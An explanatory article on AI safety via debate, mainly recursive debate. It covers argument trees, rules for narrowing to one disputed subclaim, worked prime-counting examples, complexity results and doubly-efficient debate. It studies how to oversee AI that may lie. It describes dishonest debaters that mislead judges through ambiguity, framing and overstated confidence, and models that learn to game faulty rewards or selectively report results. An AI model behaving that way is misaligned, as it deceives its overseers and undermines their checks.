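# Narrowing an AI Safety Debate to One Disputed Subclaim

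## What is an AI debate, and what does it mean to zoom into one subclaim?

AI safety via debate, usually called debate, is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides which won, and training rewards the winner. The judge is a human, or a weaker model standing in for one. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In recursive debate, a stricter form, the debaters break an argument into smaller claims, pick one they dispute, and repeat this with that claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check. The judge's ruling on that claim decides the whole debate.

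The underlying problem, called scalable oversight, is that people must reward AI work they cannot fully check, and a model trained on a faulty reward learns to earn it whether or not the work is good. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of human debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent carrying out a social science research project. The agent makes dozens of small choices, one of which might be to compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and report only the most surprising. Even an expert would struggle to catch that from the finished work. The volume of AI work also makes checking harder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers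 at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI, and found that the load on each code reviewer doubled too.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues introduce debate by sorting tasks according to how hard they are for people to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks. A person cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For still harder tasks, the flaw in a bad answer is too subtle for the person to see. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so somebody then has to criticise the criticism. Letting this exchange continue produces a debate.

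In an AI debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

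Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's own confidence isn't enough to end it, because a judge who had forgotten about the passport would have felt sure after Bob's first answer.

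The purpose of the game is to train the debaters, and a single debate proves little. Beth Barnes, who worked on the human experiments at OpenAI, told the podcast host Filan (2021) that a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing debater played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. If false answers keep losing over many debates, training favours debaters that give true ones. People do not have to judge every training debate, because a model that has learned to imitate human verdicts can judge most of them. Once training is over, the developers can take an answer without holding a debate.

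All of this depends on honesty being the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues assume that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," an empirical claim that they say could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope the game settles into an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, and that both debaters then look for the most convincing true thing to say. Although the rules don't assign anyone the false side, experimenters often do so to see whether a liar can win.

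### The argument tree

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with more layers of subclaims than the passport dispute. One AI system writes a large pull request, a bundle of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect, and a second AI system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing through each step on that input. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, claiming that the library does not behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A human can then look up the version and settle the matter without having read or understood the pull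 request.

In recursive debate, the debater who defends the claim under discussion is its **proponent**, here the coder, and the debater who disputes it is the **opponent**, here the reviewer. The smaller claims that a proponent offers in support of a larger one are **subclaims**. A **decomposition** is a set of subclaims plus a rule for deciding the larger claim based on whether they are true. The coder's trace is a decomposition in which each line is a subclaim, and the rule is that the function returns the right value if every line is right. Li and colleagues use a different rule for the claim that some statistical assumption is justified, which they count as true if a majority of the correct published papers support it. Under that rule, the larger claim can be true even if a few subclaims are false.

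The **inference step** is the move from the subclaims to the claim they support, and it can fail even when every subclaim is true. Suppose the coder argues that the pull request works because each of its functions returns the right value when run in isolation. The pull request could still crash if two of the functions overwrite the same file, and a reviewer who checked only the subclaims would miss the problem.

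Together, the decompositions form the **argument tree**, which consists of the top claim, its subclaims, their subclaims, and so on. The **leaf claim** is the claim where the narrowing stops and the judge rules. In the example, it is the coder's claim that the documentation describes the version in production. Nobody writes out most of the tree. Barnes described it to Filan as something one debater keeps in its head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. She also distinguished the argument tree, which contains only the claims that support the top one, from the game tree, which contains every reply a debater could make at every turn.

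The size of the tree depends on two numbers. The **width**, *q*, is the number of subclaims per decomposition, and the **depth**, *d*, is the number of successive decompositions between the top claim and a leaf. The pull-request dispute can be read as having a depth of three. The coder splits the whole change into the behaviour of its functions, then one function into the steps of a trace, then one step into a statement about what the documentation promises and another about which version it covers. That last split has a width of only two. Widths vary in real arguments, but theorists usually give every decomposition the same width to simplify counting. With *q* = 20 and *d* = 3, the full tree has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> = 8,000 leaf claims. A debate that decomposes only one claim at each level produces 60 subclaims, and the judge rules on one of them.

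Zooming in means leaving the other subclaims unchecked and deciding the debate by checking just one. This is reasonable only if whoever chose that subclaim had a motive to find a false one and was able to find it if it existed. When both conditions hold, a subclaim that survives checking is also evidence for the thousands that nobody checked.

### Weighing the whole exchange, or ruling on the last dispute

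The basic 2018 game has no rule about what the next statement must address. Irving and colleagues expected good play to narrow the debate, because a debater who changes the subject effectively concedes the point. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Wait, no…Hawaii!" she should have lost. They also wanted a debater to be able to win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent had made several. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team is penalized for every argument it leaves unanswered, and they worried that judges would find their rule unnatural. A judge who hears one stirring argument and one weak one may still believe the stirring one after the weak one turns out to be misleading. The rule also works poorly for arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one piece may not matter much. They suggested having debaters state how confident they are in each point,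 so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated it.

In a free-text debate, the judge reads and weighs the whole exchange, but the format doesn't require it to check anything in particular. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which a weaker model judged solutions to programming and logic problems after reading speeches by the solution's proposer and a critic. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge did much less checking of its own after the critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony to summarise.

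Human judges had trouble with free text too. Barnes and colleagues used short, tricky physics puzzles, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a request to focus on one part of the argument, or pretend not to understand it. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then raised a new question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters tended to repeat the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

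The team responded by making narrowing a rule. After each round, the debate narrows to one disputed point, which is all the next round covers. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. The judge may look back at earlier rounds to understand what the words in the last one mean, but debaters get no credit for having sounded better earlier.

Debate is designed this way in the hope that a judge who cannot weigh two large arguments can still settle one small claim. Barnes and colleagues thought that a ruling on a very small claim was more likely to carry over to subjects the judge does not understand than an assessment of the overall strength of two cases. In the most ambitious illustration, Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters narrowing a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied, to a single inference. Both debaters accept that the "free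 functor" in question is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge with no idea what a functor is can see that the conclusion follows, so Alice loses. Irving and colleagues admit that readers will feel uneasy about this, and readers are right to, because the example does not show whether people are good at checking logic full of words they do not know.

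Narrow checks also take little human time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) treat human attention as the scarce resource. They study debates in which one side writes out an entire computation, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that.

Models can also narrow a dispute by cooperating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which two models that disagree look together for the crux, which may be a premise, an inference step or a subquestion. Either model may adopt the other's answer. The judge then sees an agreed answer or an isolated point of difference. But the protocol relies on models that generally follow instructions and reason in good faith. Recursive debate is meant for the harder case, in which one debater would lie if it were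 to its advantage.

The outcome of the debate depends on the last claim, so the rules for reaching it matter, and protocols differ on them. **Branch selection** decides which disputed subclaim the debate opens next. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, as the harsher test. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proponent chooses, and Li and colleagues have the opponent draw a subclaim at random, with carefully set odds. A protocol also needs a rule for when to stop, which can be a **depth limit** fixed in advance or the point at which no live dispute remains. It must also define what counts as a flaw. A false subclaim certainly counts, and a bad inference step presumably does. Li and colleagues also count a decomposition so delicate that small errors in its subclaims would overturn the larger claim. Finally, the protocol must decide who wins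 when the judge reaches the leaf and still cannot tell who is right, and whichever side that rule favours has a reason to steer the debate towards such leaves.

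## How does a round of recursive debate run?

Barnes and colleagues wrote the fullest rules for recursive debate for their physics debates. A round starts with a claim and an objection to it. In the first round, the claim might be that the water level rises when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts, and the objection that the level stays the same. The proponent defends the claim and the opponent defends the objection. Both sides argue, object to each other's arguments, and decide which objections to accept. If they still disagree about an objection, it can become the topic of another, narrower round. Otherwise the judge rules.

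### Arguing and objecting

Both debaters write their arguments at the same time. Each argument consists of a claim or objection and two to four subclaims that support it, all within 250 characters (roughly 40 words). To save room, a debater can number a piece of text and refer to it later by number, as in "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)". The judge can trust that each number stands for the right text.

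The opponent also has to build an argument, so every round contains two decompositions. Barnes and colleagues wanted this because they had seen dishonest debaters control the framing of a problem. These debaters broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framing. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they could present their own. Both sides also write at the same time, so neither gains an advantage from speaking first or last.

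Several later protocols drop this symmetry. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used a simpler form of recursive debate as a baseline. One model decomposes the claim, and the other picks a subclaim to attack. The second debater has less work, but the first has full control of the framing.

Once both debaters have submitted their arguments, they write objections to each other's, again at the same time. Each can make as many objections as they like within another 250 characters. An objection can target one subclaim or the structure of the whole argument, including the inference step. The 2020 rules don't require the debaters to agree beforehand on how subclaims combine to settle a claim, so they can argue about the inference step in every round. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the debaters agree on this at the start, and a debater who offers a decomposition that does not fit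 the agreed rule loses immediately.

### Conceding or challenging

Each debater then concedes or challenges each objection to their own argument. A conceded objection is added to the argument as a correction. A debater who challenges an objection signals that they are "happy to die on the hill" of whether it is correct.

Suppose a debater claims there are four primes up to 10, and lists them as 2, 3, 5 and 9. The other debater objects that 9 is not prime and 7 is. The first debater should concede the objection, because the corrected list still has four numbers and the original claim is still true. Challenging the objection would make the entire debate depend on whether 9 is prime.

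If any objection has been challenged and the depth limit is above zero, one challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the depth limit drops by one. The rules don't specify how to choose among them. Whoever made the disputed subclaim is the proponent in the new round, and whoever objected to it is the opponent, so the debaters can swap roles as the debate narrows. The winner of the new round wins the whole game, though that round may lead to another.

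Because debaters can concede a subclaim, one who is right about the main question can make a careless subclaim without having to lose the whole debate over it. A debater who contests a subclaim instead has chosen to treat it as decisive.

A debater may have good reason to concede an objection that is wrong. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and the dishonest debater thinks of an objection that the judge would accept only 15% of the time. Raising it makes sense for the dishonest debater, who otherwise has a 10% chance of winning. If the honest debater would then have an 85% chance of winning by challenging the objection and an 88% chance by conceding it, it is better to concede. Under the rules, the judge must still assume that any conceded objection was more likely than not to have been valid. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this instruction was wrong and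 listed it among their unresolved concerns.

### What the judge sees

The debate goes to the judge when no challenged objections are left or the depth limit reaches zero. If the depth limit ends the debate, the last round can contain objections that nobody has had a chance to concede or challenge.

The judge receives all the rounds in one document, with instructions to focus on the final round. The opponent wins the debate if the judge decides that the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. The judge also has to assume that one debater is being honest, so clear evidence of a lie should decide the debate, and the judge can accept anything both sides agree on.

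Each debater has 250 characters for an argument and 250 for objections, so a round is at most about 1,000 characters. With a depth limit of four, a debate can have five rounds, or about 800 words in total. The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. When Barnes later advertised for people to play dishonest debaters, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, judges had five minutes and judged only the final round.

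The final round decides the game, and any subclaim from an earlier round could be the one the judge examines there. A dishonest debater therefore has to avoid every subclaim that would look false when examined, which should make it much harder to build a case for a wrong answer.

### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight.

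To defend the number nine, the dishonest debater splits the range in half and claims that there are five primes up to 10 and four between 11 and 20. The second claim is correct, so the honest debater disputes only the first, saying that there are only four primes up to 10. If the dishonest debater conceded this, the two halves would add up to eight, not nine. The dishonest debater therefore has to challenge the objection, which becomes the topic of the second round.

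In the second round, the dishonest debater has to defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10. The range is split again, and the debater claims that there are three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two more between 5 and 10.

The word "between" is deliberately ambiguous. If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7. But 5 is also one of the three primes up to 5, so it is counted twice, and the two subclaims don't add up to five different primes. If the range excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the only prime in it is 7. The dishonest debater would like to use the first meaning to defend the subclaim and the second to defend the addition.

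The honest debater deals with this through cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of the other debater saved when it made the statement. The honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. This makes the subclaim false, so the honest debater objects to it. If the copy had said that the range included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the structure of the argument instead.

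The third round is about whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10. Neither side has an unresolved objection, so the judge rules.

| Round | Range in dispute | Dishonest count | Honest count | Part left undisputed | Part opened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20 | 9 | 8 | 4 primes from 11 to 20 | Up to 10 |
| 2 | Up to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 primes up to 5 | Between 5 and 10 |
| 3 | Between 5 and 10 | 2 | 1 | None | None: the judge rules |

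The dishonest count is too high by one in every round. Splitting the range cannot remove the error, because if the total is wrong and the addition is right, at least one of the parts must be wrong too. By the third round, the judge only has to check that 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10. The honest debater then wins the debate about the primes up to 20, although the judge has checked nothing above 10.

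The example is deliberately easy, since anyone can list the primes up to 20 and the honest debater always knows which half contains the mistake. On a subject where neither debater could check the halves, the honest one might know that the total was wrong but not which half to dispute.

### From true claims to better answers

Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a revised version in which the debaters argue over answers to questions. Each debater answers the main question, then supports that answer by posing and answering subquestions. The other debater can propose a different answer to any subquestion. When the debate narrows, it moves to a subquestion with competing answers, and the judge eventually decides which of two answers is better.

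In this format, the prime debate would begin with the question "How many primes are there up to 20?" The dishonest debater would answer nine and support it by asking how many there are up to 10 (answering five) and how many there are from 11 to 20 (answering four). The honest debater would leave the count from 11 to 20 unchallenged and propose "four" as a better answer for the count up to 10. Every argument in the revised version also includes the question of which main answer the round's questions and answers support, so debaters can also dispute the inference.

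Barnes and Christiano made the change because it is often unclear whether a claim counts as true. Their example is "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so calling the sentence true seems wrong, but calling it false might suggest that there is a king with a full head of hair. To rule on the sentence, a judge must decide how to treat claims about things that do not exist, and two careful judges could agree on all the facts and still rule differently. But if the debaters are asked whether the King of France is bald, and one answers "yes" and the other "France has no king", the judge can easily say which answer is better.

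Under the earlier rules, the judge already considered whether adding the objection made the claim more accurate and helpful, so an opponent could have objected that France has no king. The revision applied the same kind of comparison to every question in the debate. The winning answer may still be bad, because the judge has to prefer one answer even when both are bad. The format therefore depends on at least one debater offering a good answer.

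Barnes explained to Filan that the judge sees only one question, each debater's answer to it, and the subquestions and answers offered in support. The judge must assume that every unchallenged answer is correct, so someone who reads the transcript may know which answer won without understanding why it is right. The limited context also makes it easier for a debater to change a word's meaning between parts of the debate, which is why the revised version kept cross-examination.

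Debaters often can't be certain of an answer, so Barnes and Christiano let them give probabilities. This creates a problem if the judge just picks the better answer. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 98% of the time. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's number looks better whenever the claim is true, so they win 98% of these debates. Training that rewards wins would teach both debaters to exaggerate their confidence.

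They dealt with this by using a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's real belief gives the best expected score. Their rule measures how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater over the other. One way to calculate this is to divide the probability one debater gave the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it, then take the natural logarithm. When the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points. When it is false, the honest debater gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points. Over 100 such claims, with 98 true and two false, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points and the honest debater about 10.6. The debaters train to maximise their expected score rather than the number of debates they win.

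Probabilities cause another difficulty when subquestions depend on each other. A dishonest debater might argue that A and B are both true, and that together they show the honest answer to be wrong. The honest debater may have good reason to think that A and B cannot both be true, but not know which is false. If the honest debater gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under the revised rules, when one debater poses a series of subquestions, both debaters answer each one assuming that the first debater's earlier answers were correct. The honest debater can then give A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of zero if A is true.

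## Why can one path stand in for the whole argument, and whose work does it save?

When a debate ends, the judge has ruled on one leaf claim and left almost all of the argument tree unchecked. That ruling can still decide the top claim, because if a claim follows from its subclaims but is false, at least one subclaim is false too. An opponent who can recognise a false subclaim at every level will eventually reach a false claim that the judge can check.

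### The argument as a proof

A decomposition is valid if the truth of all its subclaims would guarantee the truth of the claim. A valid decomposition of a false claim must therefore contain at least one false subclaim. The opponent opens a false subclaim, and the proponent has to defend it with another decomposition. If that decomposition is valid too, it gives the opponent another false subclaim to open. After *d* such decompositions, the debate reaches a false leaf claim, the judge rules against it, and the proponent loses.

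A proponent with a true claim must also be able to win. An honest proponent offers only true subclaims and supports each with more true subclaims, so whichever branch the opponent opens, the debate ends at a true leaf and the proponent wins. The proponent therefore needs both the right answer and an argument for it that holds up everywhere the opponent might look.

A win for the proponent shows more than a loss does. If the opponent plays perfectly and the proponent still wins, the claim is true. But a proponent who loses may have argued badly for a true claim, for example by saying that 7 is prime because every odd number is prime. A loss counts against the claim only if the proponent would have found a sound argument had one existed.

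Li and colleagues prove the central step for any rule for combining subclaims, including a majority vote. In their version, the proponent labels every subclaim true or false, and the agreed rule turns the labels into an answer about the larger claim. The rule gives the right answer if all the labels are right, so a wrong answer means that at least one label is wrong, and the opponent can challenge that subclaim.

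### What the proof takes for granted

The proof works only if the decompositions are valid, the opponent can recognise a false branch, and the judge rules correctly at the leaf.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are seven primes up to 20, based on the subclaims that there are four up to 10 and three from 12 to 20. Both subclaims are true, since the primes from 12 to 20 are 13, 17 and 19. The total is wrong because the split leaves out 11. If the rules allow the opponent to open only subclaims, the opponent can't find a false one, and the dishonest debater wins. The opponent must also be able to dispute the inference step.

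The opponent also has to pick the false subclaim at every level. In a tree of width 10 and depth 6, where each false claim has exactly one false subclaim, an opponent who picks at random reaches the false leaf in one debate out of a million. One who picks correctly 90% of the time at each level reaches it in only 53% of debates, because 0.9<sup>6</sup> is about 0.53. If neither debater can tell which subclaim is false, a true leaf is very weak evidence for the top claim.

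Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go. The best opening move depends on a tree of possible games far too large to examine, but one game between strong players is evidence about which move is best. A game in which either player is weak would be much poorer evidence. They worry that a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies the opponent cannot refute, so they suggest using two copies of the same model.

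In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters who are properly motivated to debate, one of whom is truthful. Using two copies of one model makes the debaters equally able, but the copies also share mistaken beliefs, so neither will dispute a false subclaim that both accept.

The judge's ruling on the leaf has to be right because no other rulings can offset a mistake. If a judge would get 99% of the leaves right in a tree with a million of them, the judge would still be wrong on 10,000. A dishonest opponent attacking a sound argument needs to reach only one true leaf that the judge would call false. The judge's accuracy on a typical leaf may be a poor guide to how often the right side wins, because the debaters choose which leaf the judge sees.

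Irving and colleagues are particularly concerned about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Both debaters might accept a premise that the judge rejects, so neither would have a reason to examine it. The researchers suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, or training judges. A majority vote would help with random mistakes, but much less with a bias that most judges share.

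### Halving a long computation

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a much larger version of the prime-counting problem, which asks how many primes there are among the 2<sup>60</sup> numbers (about a billion billion) that can be written with 60 binary digits. Alice states the number of primes in the whole range and in the lower half, which also fixes her count for the upper half. As in the debate about the primes up to 20, Bob disputes one half and Alice splits it again. After 60 halvings, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

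The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number, whereas the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite for finding the total directly takes slightly more than 2<sup>30</sup> steps, about a billion. Bob's job is much harder than the judge's because he has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong.

Halving works on a long computation as well as on a range of numbers, even though each step depends on the one before, if the debaters state what the computer's memory contains at the midpoint. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the starting state and disagree about the final one. Alice states what she thinks the state was halfway through. If Bob disagrees, they examine the first half, and if he agrees, they examine the second. Either way, the remaining stretch is half as long and has an agreed start and a disputed end. Twenty halvings reduce a computation of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) steps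 to a single step, which the judge can carry out.

This protocol works only if each step has one correct result. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose a series of outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely together. For example, she could claim that a fair coin landed heads 20 times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million. Examining only one of those tosses cannot expose the lie.

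Halving is one example of a general result about **PSPACE**, the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, with no limit on time. "Polynomially" means no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its cube. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge that runs in polynomial time and a debate of polynomial length in which optimal play gives the right answer.

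Without debaters, such a judge can solve only problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one debater offers an answer and the judge checks it, they can solve problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Adding an opponent who replies allows harder questions, such as whether Alice has a move that works against every move by Bob. Each further reply extends the range of questions, and a polynomial number of replies covers all of PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulations that run for exponentially many steps.

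The mathematics is much older than AI debate. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, traces the link between debates and PSPACE to 1976 work by Chandra and Stockmeyer. Irving and colleagues applied it to supervising AI, and they call it an analogy because they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem limits the judge's time but not the computation the debaters need to play optimally.

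### How much the judge reads

A tree with a width of 10 and a depth of 6 has 10<sup>6</sup>, or 1,000,000, leaf claims. Across all six levels, it contains 1,111,110 subclaims and 111,111 inference steps. A debate follows one path through the tree, so the judge reads 10 subclaims at each level, 60 in total, along with six inference steps and one leaf. Adding another level would multiply the number of leaves by ten but give the judge only ten more subclaims to read.

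Trees of different shapes can have the same number of leaves. The table's last column gives the share of debates in which the opponent reaches the false leaf, assuming each level has one false subclaim and the opponent picks it 90% of the time.

| Width and depth | Leaf claims | Subclaims the judge meets | Inference steps | False leaf reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 2, *d* = 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 20 | 12% |
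| *q* = 10, *d* = 6 | 1,000,000 | 60 | 6 | 53% |
| *q* = 100, *d* = 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 3 | 73% |

Halving gives the judge the least to read, but it requires the most correct choices in a row. This comparison makes halving look somewhat worse than it is, since finding one false subclaim among 100 is probably harder than choosing between two.

These counts leave out several sources of extra work. In Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, the opponent also wrote an argument in every round, which could roughly double the number of subclaims. Objections and cross-examination added more text. The leaf might also make no sense on its own if it used a term that a debater had defined three rounds earlier.

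Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time. The PSPACE result would still hold if the judge saw only a small part of the debate, but they suspect that human judges would make more mistakes this way.

A subclaim can also be very long. In the halving protocol, each midpoint describes the computer's entire memory. If the memory holds a million bits, 20 midpoints come to 20 million bits, far too much for a person to read.

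In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid these long descriptions by having the opponent point to an error directly. They treat a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. With 2<sup>20</sup> gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify Bob's gate, one bit for its output and two for its inputs, for a total of 23 bits from a transcript of more than a million.

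They also prove that the judge can't do much better than this. If the right answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. But the judge in this result only reads single bits and checks a logic gate, which takes no judgement, while a leaf claim in a debate about a research project could take an expert an hour to check.

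### Who does the rest of the work?

The judge can read even less if the debaters write more. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a voter who is too busy to follow a debate between two candidates and hears only a few randomly chosen "sound bites". The paper proves that, with the right debate format, these are enough to work out who won. The voter reads the same number of bits however long the debate is, and the method works for exactly the problems in PSPACE.

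The proponent can always convince the voter of a true claim, and the opponent can play so that the voter accepts a false claim at most half the time. Checking the same debate ten times, with a fresh random selection each time, reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in 1,000.

Random sampling would normally miss a single lie in a long text. Condon and colleagues deal with this by having the debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, so that any small change in content changes a large share of the bits. At the end, the proponent adds a coded proof that an ordinary judge who read everything would have accepted the claim. A lie then leaves traces throughout the text, so a judge who reads only a few random bits has a good chance of catching it.

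The extra work falls on the debaters. Drucker explains that in the 1995 design, each debater has to describe all the earlier moves again at every turn. This roughly squares the length of the debate, and other parts of the design lengthen it further. In Drucker's own version, the debate is much shorter, and its length is nearly proportional to the size of the circuit an ordinary judge would use. This version still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

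The voter's method also requires the rules for judging the debate to be written as an explicit program or circuit, which nobody can do for human judgement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as a black box, which people can question without being able to inspect how it produces its answers. They note that the main theorems behind this kind of random checking fail when a computation can consult a black box. They recover the saving by having an opponent say where to check.

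Their method is called **doubly-efficient debate** because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Suppose an AI system needs *T* steps to solve a problem. The simplest version works like the circuit debate, with Alice writing out every step and the judge checking only the one that Bob disputes. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, so for a million steps it is roughly 20 times the work of solving the problem alone, ignoring constant factors. The number of questions humans must answer does not grow with *T*. The honest debater can win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

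Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to draft long legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so somebody has to check every passage. Having experts read every draft in full during training would be far too expensive. In a doubly-efficient debate, they would read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

The method saves human time, but Alice must still write out the complete argument, which people could have checked step by step given enough time, and Bob must look through it for mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that applying this method to a full argument tree of width *q* and depth *d* would take one human judgement but around *q*<sup>*d*</sup> steps of work by the debaters. With a width of 10, a depth of 6 means writing out about a million leaves, which a computer might manage, but a depth of 12 means writing out about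 a trillion.

Recursive debate avoids this by leaving most of the tree unwritten, but the opponent then has to know which branch is false without seeing the steps below it. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent can see every step, and each is small enough to check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues would also keep the debaters working after training. They would run the debate each time someone used the model, without human judges, and trust the answer unless the opponent pointed out a flaw. Irving and colleagues would drop the debate once training ended.

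Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately how people would answer any question. They suggest that this may overestimate the models. They leave open what happens if the human judgements themselves are wrong on some questions.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which human answers are probabilistic. Suppose an AI system is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and it leaves out a study because of a flawed method. It must estimate the share of people who would call the method flawed, say three-quarters. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to its estimate.

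The number of raters does not depend on the length of the review, but it can still be enormous. It depends on how strongly a small error in the estimates could affect the final answer. If the probability of the final answer can shift by no more than the largest error in any single estimate, the published protocol requires about 20 million human judgements to settle one dispute. Proofs like this one often use larger constants than necessary, and a practical version would probably need far fewer judgements.

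This approach doesn't work for conclusions that a single error can change. The 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives the example of a large survey. A few wrong responses hardly affect the share of people who answered yes, but one wrong response changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even.

Chen and colleagues use this difference to do without the opponent. If a conclusion would survive errors in a small share of the human judgements behind it, the judge can check a random sample of them. If it would survive errors in up to 1%, the number of checks is roughly 100 times some constant. Their protocol adds cryptographic checks so that a single AI system cannot change its account after it learns which judgements the judge will examine. The method doesn't work when the conclusion depends on every judgement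 being right, because without something like an opponent to find the one error, the judge would have to check them all.

### Evidence that adds up

Many real arguments rest on several separate pieces of evidence and can survive losing one. A historian might date a letter by its paper, handwriting, spelling, watermark and the events it mentions. Suppose these five clues are independent and each triples the odds in favour of a particular date. Starting from even odds, all five together bring them to 243 to 1. If an opponent shows that the handwriting is no evidence for that date, the odds are still 81 to 1. A rule that awards the debate to whoever refutes one point would make the opponent the winner here, despite being almost certainly wrong about the date.

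Irving and colleagues would have the historian state how much each clue should count, so that the opponent could win only by showing one weight was too high. But a historian who gave the handwriting too much weight could lose despite being right about the date.

The concession rule of Barnes and colleagues lets the historian accept that the handwriting is worthless as evidence and continue with odds of 81 to 1.

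Irving and colleagues also suggest having one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. For example, if an expert dated the handwriting partly by looking at the watermark, the historian would be counting some of the same evidence twice. Each clue could be accurate, but the historian would be wrong to combine them as if they were independent. Irving and colleagues expect people to find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and say that the idea needs experiments.

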